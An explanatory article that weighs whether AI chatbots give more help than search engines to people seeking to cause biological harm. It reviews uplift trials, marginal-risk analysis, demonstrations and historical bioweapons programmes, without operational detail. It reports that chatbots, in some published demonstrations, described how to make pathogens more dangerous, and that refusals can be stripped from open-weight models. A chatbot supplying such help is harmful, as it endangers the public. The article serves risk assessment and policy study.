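# Do AI chatbots make dangerous information-seeking more dangerous than a search engine does?

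## What the comparison with a search engine means

An AI chatbot is a conversational interface to a large language model (LLM), a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers. Since about 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have argued over what happens when someone asks a chatbot for help with causing serious harm, especially with biological agents. Much of the relevant text is already public. A search engine will find textbooks, journal articles, videos and forum threads, and LLMs learned largely from similar material. The dispute is therefore about how much further the same person, with the same aim, gets with a chatbot than without one.

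A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers have to approximate the comparison between doing it with a chatbot and doing it without one. They usually run a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, divided 153 people this way for eight weeks of laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had ten of their 57 participants alternate between tasks with chatbots and tasks without, so that each served as their own comparison. No participant in either study had a harmful aim, and the researchers held the aim constant by giving everyone the same kind of task.

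People in the internet-only group can use search engines, websites and videos, but not chatbots. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the other group could use all of these and chatbots as well, so the trial measured what a chatbot adds to a search engine. It did not compare a chatbot alone with a search engine alone.

The improvement a chatbot makes to a person's performance, compared with working without it, is usually called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes different uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute means harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. The word also implies that the chatbot helps. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews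 with 16 researchers experienced in such studies, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because not every study finds an improvement.

A novice is a person with little or no laboratory experience, but the cut-off varies by study. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues admitted people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most laboratory studies will probably recruit college students, who tend to be highly motivated and somewhat familiar with AI. Their results may not apply to people who lack both that motivation and that familiarity.

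A study's setting matters as much as the people in it. In silico work, such as answering questions, writing a plan or designing a sequence, is done on a computer or on paper. In a wet lab, people handle cells, liquids and DNA, and success also depends on know-how that is hard to write down. Zhang and colleagues' study was in silico and Hong and colleagues' was in a wet lab, so they measured different things, though both call the result uplift.

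### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied a broader form of the idea behind the internet-only group to open models. Anyone can run and alter these models because their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. They proposed judging open models by marginal risk, which is how much the models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

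The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk, assesses how easily society could defend against any new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough on its own to show a marginal risk.

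One researcher may find that a language model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and conclude that the model is dangerous. Another may find the same information on the internet and conclude that the model adds no risk. Both findings can be true, but the researchers reach opposite conclusions because the first did not account for the risk that exists without the model.

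The second researcher's inference also has a gap, because the fact that something was possible before does not settle how many people could do it, or how well. One of Kapoor and colleagues' own cases shows this. People could make fake sexual pictures of real people with image-editing software long before AI could produce them. Kapoor and colleagues still judge the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because people without editing skills can use them, users can adapt them to a particular victim, and defences are weak. They judge the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders can use the same models.

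Early work on chatbots and biology often did not compare chatbots with internet search. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point to a 2023 classroom exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. No group attempted the same task with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added to what was already public. Later studies added such a group. Across AI evaluation more broadly, however, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

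Proponents of marginal risk acknowledge its limits. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its harms, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It also depends on the reference point. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a "boiling frog" problem: if evaluators compare each new model with the tools of the day, including last year's models, each step can look small while the total change since plain web search grows large.

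### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

People who disagree about chatbots often have different effects in mind. The mildest is speed, where a person finds in an afternoon what would otherwise have taken a week. A stronger claim is that chatbots make an attempt more likely to succeed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, framed this in terms of whether novices could use AI to do wet-lab tasks that would otherwise be out of reach. Chatbots might also increase the number of people who try. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) suggests that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more groups and individuals may attempt it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

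These effects can occur separately, and they call for different evidence. Researchers can measure speed by timing people, and they can measure the chance of success by running a trial. A trial can't measure the number of attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task. Measuring attempts requires evidence about what people do outside experiments.

The effects also compound. A person can use the time saved on reading to try again, and two independent tries at a step with a 50% chance of success give a 75% chance of getting through it. If twice as many people try and each is 1.8 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes rises by a factor of 3.6.

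### A chain of five steps

Causing harm with a biological agent takes several stages, and finding information is an early one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project has five necessary steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3.1%. If a chatbot raises the chance of completing one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 5.6%.

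Studies can report that change as a risk ratio or an absolute difference. The risk ratio is the success rate with the chatbot divided by the success rate without it, here 1.8. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad, but in these studies the "risk" is the chance of completing the task. The absolute difference is the success rate with the chatbot minus the rate without it, here 2.5 percentage points. The same kind of help can produce very different figures, depending on which step in the chain it affects.

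| What changes | Overall chance before | Overall chance after | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step rises from 50% to 90%; the others stay at 50% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 | 2.5 points |
| One step rises from 90% to 95%; the others stay at 50% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 1.06 | 0.3 points |
| All five steps rise from 50% to 60% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 4.7 points |
| One step rises from 5% to 50%; the others stay at 90% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 10 | 29.5 points |

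The person in the bottom row starts with nearly the same overall chance of success as the person in the top row, but faces a bottleneck, a step so unlikely to succeed that it keeps the overall chance low. Perfect help with the four easy steps would raise this person's chance only from 3.3% to 5%, whereas help with the hard step multiplies it by ten. If the hard step is handling living cells and the chatbot helps only with reading, a large gain on a reading test means a small gain overall. When all five steps are equally hard, modest help with every step raises the overall chance more than near-perfect help with one.

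Any report of a trial should give both the risk ratio and the absolute difference. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of participants with chatbots succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. That is a risk ratio of 1.25 and a difference of about 14 percentage points. At a starting rate of 4%, the same ratio would mean a difference of one percentage point. For the main outcome, a sequence of three tasks, 4 of 77 people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, a drop of about a fifth, but one more success in the chatbot group would have made the counts equal. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that are plausible given the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

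The main weakness of this arithmetic is that real steps are not independent. A careful and persistent person is likely to do well at several steps, and a careless one to fail at several. In the extreme case, half of people would succeed at every step and the other half at none. Each step would still show a 50% success rate, but the overall rate would be 50% instead of 3.1%. A study's design can also make one step depend on another. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so those who reached the later task were a selected group. Multiplying success rates from different studies therefore gives a rough estimate at best.

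### Search engines that write answers

The internet-only group was easier to define when a search engine returned a list of links. Google now places AI Overviews, which are summaries written by an LLM, above many of its results. Google said that the feature passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google also offers AI Mode, which splits a question into many searches, writes one answer with links and accepts follow-up questions, according to Rijo (2026), *Explaining AI Mode*. This makes it effectively a chatbot. AI Mode still accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in Goodwin (2026), *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

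If the internet-only group can see AI summaries in search results, a study compares one LLM with another, so researchers remove the summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbot sites on the devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in their internet-only group still reported occasional use of AI tools. Zhang and colleagues had participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries, but could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere.

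Comparing chatbots with AI-free search is somewhat unrealistic. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment on learning to program, acknowledges that its search group worked with AI Overviews disabled, although students ordinarily see them. The right control depends on the question. Researchers need search without AI to learn what LLMs have added to the older web, but they need search as it now is to learn what a dedicated chatbot adds for someone who opens a browser today. If the AI summaries help at all, the gap in the second comparison will probably be narrower. That would not be reassuring, because part of the uplift would now come from the search engine.

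### Models with and without safeguards

The chatbots being compared also vary. Companies safeguard their public products by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers, which are filters of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards in place, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. A public product can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had kept the same name but begun to refuse far more often between the planning of an experiment and its start.

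*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends testing models both with and without safeguards and requires developers to state which safeguards were active. Testing without safeguards approximates what someone who has bypassed them could get from the model, while testing with them shows what the product does for an ordinary user. The standard cites OpenAI evaluations in which the model unexpectedly scored higher with safeguards, perhaps because the changes that remove refusals also damage performance.

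If a model without safeguards gives participants little uplift, that is fairly good evidence that the public version of the same model would also have given similar people little. More skilled users might still gain more, as might people using later models. If the uplift is large, the result doesn't show how much of it people could get from the public version. When a model is tested with safeguards on, a poor result may mean that the model lacked the necessary information or that its safeguards blocked the answer. Whether safeguards were on matters much less for models with public weights, because anyone who can retrain such a model can also remove its refusals.

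## What a chatbot could add to a search engine

A traditional search engine returns links, and the reader must read them and piece the information together. In 2023 Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote that LLMs can do three things such a search engine cannot: combine knowledge from many sources, fit an explanation to a non-expert, and raise points the reader did not know to ask about. He argued that LLMs could therefore become better than search engines at teaching dangerous material, but left open whether the models of 2023 already were. He also expected chatbots to help with laboratory work by giving instructions and working out why an experiment had failed.

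### From links to an answer

An experiment with a harmless task shows what combining sources involves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. People with a search engine had to find the measurements for both cars and calculate the ratios, while people with a tool built on GPT-3.5 could put the whole question in one query. The GPT-3.5 group averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search engine group. On routine comparisons the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

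That result fits the view that a chatbot delivers the same material faster. But comparing two cars is easy enough that nearly everyone with a search engine eventually succeeded. When the relevant facts are scattered across specialist papers, some searchers will give up or combine them incorrectly. A tool that saves time may then also help some people succeed who otherwise wouldn't.

A chatbot can also explain a technical passage at whatever level the reader asks for. A searcher who lands on a paper for specialists has to look up each unfamiliar term or find a simpler page, which may not cover the same point. Novices should benefit most, since experts can read the original.

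However, some of that saved work may be how people learn. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned about a topic from LLM summaries risked shallower knowledge than people who used web links, even when the core facts were the same (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In one of the experiments, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing whether its writers had used an LLM or web search. They found the advice written after LLM searches less helpful and less informative, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun infer that LLMs may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. Ratings of written advice are only indirect evidence for that, but earlier studies also found shallow learning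 and over-reliance, alongside convenience or better quality, according to *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026).

### Questions the reader would not have asked

A search engine needs a query, but people exploring an unfamiliar subject have trouble putting what they need into accurate keywords, as the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes. *Conversational Browsing* (2020) traces this observation to an early dialogue system called THOMAS, whose designers assumed that users often cannot state what they want but will recognise it when they see it.

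A beginner whose bread won't rise may search for better yeast and never think about the temperature of the kitchen. To learn that temperature matters, they would have to ask a baker or keep reading until a page happened to mention it. A chatbot might mention it when asked about yeast. Of Sandbrink's three differences, this one adds the most beyond speed, because extra hours of searching do little for someone who doesn't know there is something to look for.

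Chatbots may not do this reliably. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary chatbots share a weakness with search engines, because both answer only the question the user asks. The paper introduces a system in which several LLM agents question one another while the user listens and occasionally steers. Of 20 people who tried it, 70% preferred it to a search engine and 78% preferred it to an ordinary chatbot that looks things up on the web. The test did not measure whether they learned more, and the chatbot in it is two years old.

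Sandbrink's illustration has the same gap. He suggests that the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, overlooked a basic point that ChatGPT readily explained in June 2023. Sandbrink already knew which point to look for when he tested the chatbot, whereas the cult's scientist, by his account, did not.

### Follow-up questions and failed attempts

Chatbots can also keep track of a conversation, so users can ask follow-up questions without repeating their circumstances. With a search engine, they have to restate those circumstances in a new query, and the answer may be on a page that assumes different ones. Before chatbots, the closest equivalent to a follow-up question was asking a person, on a forum or in a laboratory, which someone with a harmful aim has good reason to avoid. Commercial chatbots are not private either, since companies monitor accounts.

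Diagnosing a failure is harder with a search engine than with a chatbot. The searcher must turn a symptom into keywords, find someone who reported the same problem, and judge whether the same cause applies. A chatbot user can describe what happened, or with many current models upload a photograph, and get a list of likely causes with ways to check each. Sandbrink thought such help could rescue a project that had written instructions but kept failing.

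The quality of the diagnosis depends on what the user reports. The beginner with the flat loaf may not mention the cold kitchen, for the same reason they did not search for it, and a photograph of the loaf will not show it. Hong and colleagues raise this problem in discussing their laboratory trial, saying that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. Participants both with and without chatbots rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

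### The case that chatbots add little

The simplest objection is that the facts are already public. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon, because they gave no information that wasn't already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues cited that conclusion in support of their own. The objection is strong for a single well-documented fact, which a search engine can find in seconds and trace to its source.

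The objection is weaker for the kinds of help that Sandbrink describes, because a chatbot could help people find, understand and apply information without containing any new facts. But the objection does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims uplift.

A second objection is that even if chatbots inform people better, this may not bring them much closer to carrying out an attack. Peppin and colleagues stress that the later stages of an attack need equipment, materials and trained people. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access required. Sceptics can cite that number as evidence that the barriers are high, but people worried about chatbots can reply that chatbots might enlarge the group.

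*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, answers this objection. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower the practical barriers in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get past them. It adds that a person who knows of more dangerous agents could do more damage, so knowledge raises the expected harm even if the other barriers stay in place. These arguments justify testing knowledge, but they don't establish how much a gain in knowledge changes the chance of success, which Peppin and colleagues say nobody had studied.

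The third objection is that a chatbot's confident errors could leave a novice worse off than a search engine would. Search results at least let a reader see when sources disagree. For every participant's last task, Spatharioti and colleagues chose a pair of cars whose cargo space they knew the LLM tended to get wrong. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the LLM. Of the 51 people using the LLM, 30 asked only one question, and 23 of those 30 accepted a wrong answer. Afterwards, the LLM group rated their tool as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

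In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the figures the model was unsure about. Accuracy on the hard item rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%, mostly because people asked again. The first experiment used GPT-3.5 and the second used GPT-3, which is older still, so neither shows how often a current chatbot errs. They are better evidence that people seldom check a fluent answer unless something prompts them to. Someone following a chatbot's instructions would have such a prompt if their experiment failed, whereas the shoppers had none, but a novice could not work out from the failure alone which instruction was wrong.

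### The sceptical view of 2024 and later findings

In a December 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the public LLMs of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with having the internet. Only three of the studies they reviewed compared LLMs with internet access. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, found no statistically significant gain, meaning no difference larger than chance could readily produce. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. Peppin and colleagues counted this as non-significant too, although their own table calls the significance unclear. With so few participants, a real gain could easily have gone undetected. Peppin and colleagues warned against reading their review as dismissing the risk from future models.

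A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead emphasized growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, for novices and experts alike. This evidence came partly from models' rising scores on tests of expertise, which do not compare people who have a chatbot with people who do not. The report noted that key evidence remains confidential, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

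In one of two larger studies from 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This result is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' argument that chatbots merely repeat what a search would have found. In the other study, a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no gain from chatbots on the main outcome, and few people succeeded with or without them. That result is consistent with the sceptics' older warning that getting information is only one step towards causing harm.

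Opinion remained divided in September 2026. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk to be relatively limited, according to a Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis (enikos.gr, *New York Times*). *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Both judgements can be right, because the survey covered AI in general and included the next two to three years.

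### Two demonstrations without a comparison group

Much of the public alarm about chatbots comes from demonstrations. The best-known early one is the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Peppin and colleagues criticised. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports the exercise, in which non-scientist students and instructors split into three groups of three or four and had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

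The exercise supports a much weaker conclusion. Soice and colleagues describe it as qualitative, with no detailed records and no prompts repeated under fixed conditions, and they relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. Students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell which findings came from the chatbots. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which gave them a head start over most novices. No one tried any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues also acknowledge that the chatbots missed an important requirement for one of the viruses and could not yet guide a non-expert to a reliable result.

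The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) reported a second set of demonstrations, with more experienced users and newer models. It drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, had tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company he would not name. He said it described how to make a pathogen more dangerous and how to attack people with it, and that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Other transcripts came from public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Several were from Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who had conceived the 2023 exercise, so this set is not fully independent of that exercise.

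Relman's remark is the closest either demonstration comes to Sandbrink's third difference. As an expert, Relman is presumably harder to surprise than a novice. He could also judge the point's value at once, which a novice might not be able to do.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that the transcripts lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text was very different from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said that the example it commented on did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests.

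The New York Times also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together, but he too worried about experienced users. If Kuhn and Palacios are right, skilled users gain more from such conversations than novices, who have been the focus of most of the debate.

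None of this measures uplift, which is the difference between the success rates with a chatbot and with a search engine. A demonstration provides neither rate. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices could produce a workable plan with a chatbot. If 28 of 100 could do so with a search engine, the chatbot adds two percentage points. If only three could, it adds 27 points and multiplies the success rate by ten. A frightening transcript could occur in either case. It doesn't even show that the success rate with a chatbot is above zero, because no one has carried out the plan to see whether it works.

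Scientists who want to warn the public will also share their most worrying conversations with chatbots, and readers don't learn how many dull or mistaken ones the scientists left out. Much of the detail stays secret, for good reason, so others can't repeat the same task with a search engine. The companies' replies are weak too, because people cannot always find and understand public information unaided. A transcript can show that a particular model gave a particular answer once, which is enough to establish that a safeguard failed.

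### What each side predicts

Both sides expect chatbots to save time and to write answers that experts find impressive, so evidence of either cannot show which side is right. They disagree about what happens when people have ample time, meet an error or have to carry out a procedure.

| Evidence | If chatbots add a great deal | If chatbots mainly repackage public text |
|---|---|---|
| Written tasks with ample time | The chatbot group stays well ahead | The internet-only group largely catches up |
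| Novices and experts | Novices gain most, because the chatbot supplies what they lack | Experts gain most, because they can spot errors |
| Laboratory work | More novices finish, and more recover after a failure | Gains on paper shrink or vanish |
| Conversations | Chatbots raise unasked points and users act on them | Users get what they ask for and miss mistakes |
| Newer models | Gains spread from written work to practical work | Practical results change little |

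The sceptical column combines the claim that chatbots only repeat public text with the claim that hands-on skill is the real obstacle. Someone may accept that chatbots explain biology far better than a search engine and still hold the second claim. A large gain on written tasks is evidence against only the first claim. Testing the second requires laboratory evidence, and a trial that finds no gain supports it only if the trial was large enough to detect one.

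## Know-how that is hard to write down

The claim that hands-on skill is the real obstacle depends on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist and philosopher, named it in the 1960s and summed it up as "we know more than we can tell" (quoted in Robinson, 2024, a paper on intelligence analysis). For example, a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and memorising a written explanation would not be enough to keep a beginner upright.

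Polanyi argued that scientists rely on inherited practices and unspoken standards as well as stated methods, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) explains that scientists acquire this know-how by working in teams and learning by doing, and cannot readily get it from journal articles. Discussions of biological weapons often left it out. When Marris and colleagues reviewed the literature on synthetic biology and biosecurity, the term "tacit knowledge" appeared in none of the influential policy reports they list.

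### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, later divided tacit knowledge into three types, according to EBSCO. Writers on biological weapons similarly divide it into weak, somatic and communal knowledge.

Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but usually don't. A published method may leave out the brand of plastic tube, for instance, because nobody thought it mattered. According to Hunt's *Inventing the Methods Section*, the Center for Open Science reported in 2021 that it could not design a repeat of any of 193 cancer experiments without asking the original scientists for details. A chatbot learns from text, so it can supply such a detail only if somebody recorded it or if the model can infer it from similar cases. Its advantage over a search engine is greatest when the detail is in a thesis or forum thread that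 the searcher would never have found.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. The standard example is pipetting, or moving small, exact amounts of liquid with a hand-held tool. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. An experiment's written procedure, called a protocol, may include the instruction "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the pipette. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera had slightly exaggerated the difficulty, and that basic coordination and some familiarity with the tool are enough for most solutions.

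Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team, and no member has all of it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يسكتشف سر «الأيدي السحرية» للعلماء*, an Arabic newspaper article about scientists with "magic hands", describes how a company can develop a promising drug, pass the protocol to its manufacturing team, and find that the drug no longer works. One possible cause is that each person who made the first batches corrected for something the others never noticed, so none of them could have written a complete account.

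Real skills often mix these kinds. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists working on lasers reported measurements of sapphire so much better than Western ones that scientists in the West suspected them of inventing the results. Both groups hung the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visitor from there showed a British laboratory that his colleagues had used oil from their own skin instead of animal grease. The British scientists still took about a year to match the results. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, tells this story in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks the visit also gave the British scientists a reason to keep trying, because it proved that the result was possible. A chatbot could pass on the one-sentence tip about skin oil if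 anyone had published it, but the scientists would still need the year of practice.

### Programmes that had materials and documents

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the main historical case for taking tacit knowledge seriously. It draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She argues that the programmes usually had the right organisms, equipment and scientific papers, or could get them, and that their main difficulty was creating the knowledge to use them and passing it on. Governments and analysts had often assumed that anyone who had these things could make a weapon.

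She blames the assumption partly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is extremely hard to produce, so analysts can judge its progress by its access to these materials. Most materials and equipment for biology have legitimate uses and are on sale, so analysts who apply the same test conclude that biological weapons are easy to make. In her view, the difficulty comes after the materials are acquired, because living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling.

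One of her Soviet examples is Vector, a virology institute that opened in the 1970s with leading civilian virologists. She told Hear This Idea that they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute were training them. The Americans started with scientists from leading universities, but none had experience with weapons work. Veterans of that effort told her that they had worked for about two decades before they felt they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

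Another Soviet case tests written instructions more directly. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to achieve production, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

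These cases are good evidence that documents were not enough for those projects, but weaker evidence about what an individual could do today. Stepnogorsk was a factory making a military weapon, and someone who wanted to cause harm on a smaller scale could skip much of what its staff had to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that small groups usually begin with far less expertise than Vector did, so they have more to learn even if they attempt less. The programmes also predate the modern internet and chatbots.

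Her interviews are also a reason to be careful with expert opinion, because people who have practised a skill for years can forget that they had to learn it. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he first said that it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way.

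### Aum Shinrikyo and the causes of failure

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientific staff. *Barriers to Bioweapons* reports that the cult spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. People on both sides of the chatbot debate cite the cult because its failures had several causes.

Olvera writes that the cult's steps may have looked correct on paper, but its specialists, who included microbiologists, lacked the experience to see that what they had made would not work. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says instead that the people in the programme had essentially no relevant training, and that whatever biology its head knew did not apply to the agents he had chosen. She and Olvera agree that the cult lacked experience with this kind of work.

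Sandbrink interprets the case differently. He suggests that the cult's lead scientist missed a basic point, and he also describes a laboratory procedure that failed even though the cult had written instructions for it. He argues that an AI assistant might have helped the cult make the procedure work. He acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons, and that tacit knowledge remains a "crucial open question".

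His first example is a missing fact, which is what a chatbot can most easily supply. The second is harder to classify. A chatbot might have identified the problem if the procedure failed because of an undocumented detail. But if the cause was poor technique, a list of likely causes would have helped only someone able to recognise the right one and correct it. It is unclear from Sandbrink's and Olvera's accounts which it was. A reader of Olvera's essay also objected that the cult was unusually incompetent, so its failure may be weak evidence of what a more methodical group could do.

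Some failures had little to do with skill. A secret programme has to keep its staff from talking, so the person who could solve a problem may never hear about it. It also has to appoint people it can trust. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and how South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Libya and Iraq both bought centrifuges for enriching uranium but had nobody who knew how to use them, so the machines were still in their crates when inspectors found them. Although that example is nuclear, it shows that a purchase can be weak evidence of a programme's abilities.

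The table sorts the main cases by what was missing. None of these programmes had a chatbot, so the last column is inference.

| Case | What was missing | What a chatbot might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's lead scientist reportedly missed a basic point | A fact | It could have explained the point, perhaps without being asked |
| A procedure failed at Aum despite written instructions | An undocumented detail, technique or both | It could have suggested causes, if the user described the failure well |
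| Stepnogorsk could not repeat another institute's process | The designers' know-how, and adaptation to a new site | It could have helped plan tests, but not supplied what nobody had recorded |
| Vector's virologists needed five years of training | Practice at specialised work | It could have shortened the reading more than the practice |
| Iraq and South Africa favoured loyalty over competence | Good organisation | Very little, unless it allowed them to manage with fewer people |

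The last possibility could matter most for small groups. Someone in a secret programme who cannot consult a colleague could ask a chatbot instead. Sandbrink expected that AI that can do scientific work by itself might eventually let a few people do what once took a large team, which would make it much easier to coordinate in secret. Such AI would need to be far more capable than a chatbot that answers questions.

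Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also disagree about communal knowledge, and their predictions differ partly because they define the term differently. Sandbrink uses it for knowledge that comes from combining several fields of expertise, which suits a model trained on all of them. He expected AI assistants to lower this barrier and the one formed by weak tacit knowledge, but thought somatic knowledge would stay largely out of their reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it for knowledge that a particular team creates by working together, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. That knowledge isn't in any library, so no model could have been trained on it.

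### Whether words are enough

People predicted the end of the tacit knowledge barrier long before chatbots existed. Marris and colleagues quote an earlier article that described synthetic biology as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces similar predictions to the 1980s and lists DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR among the technologies that prompted them. These earlier predictions are a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but they don't show that the barrier never weakens. Revill and Jefferson, who also think that analysts neglect tacit knowledge, conclude that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier.

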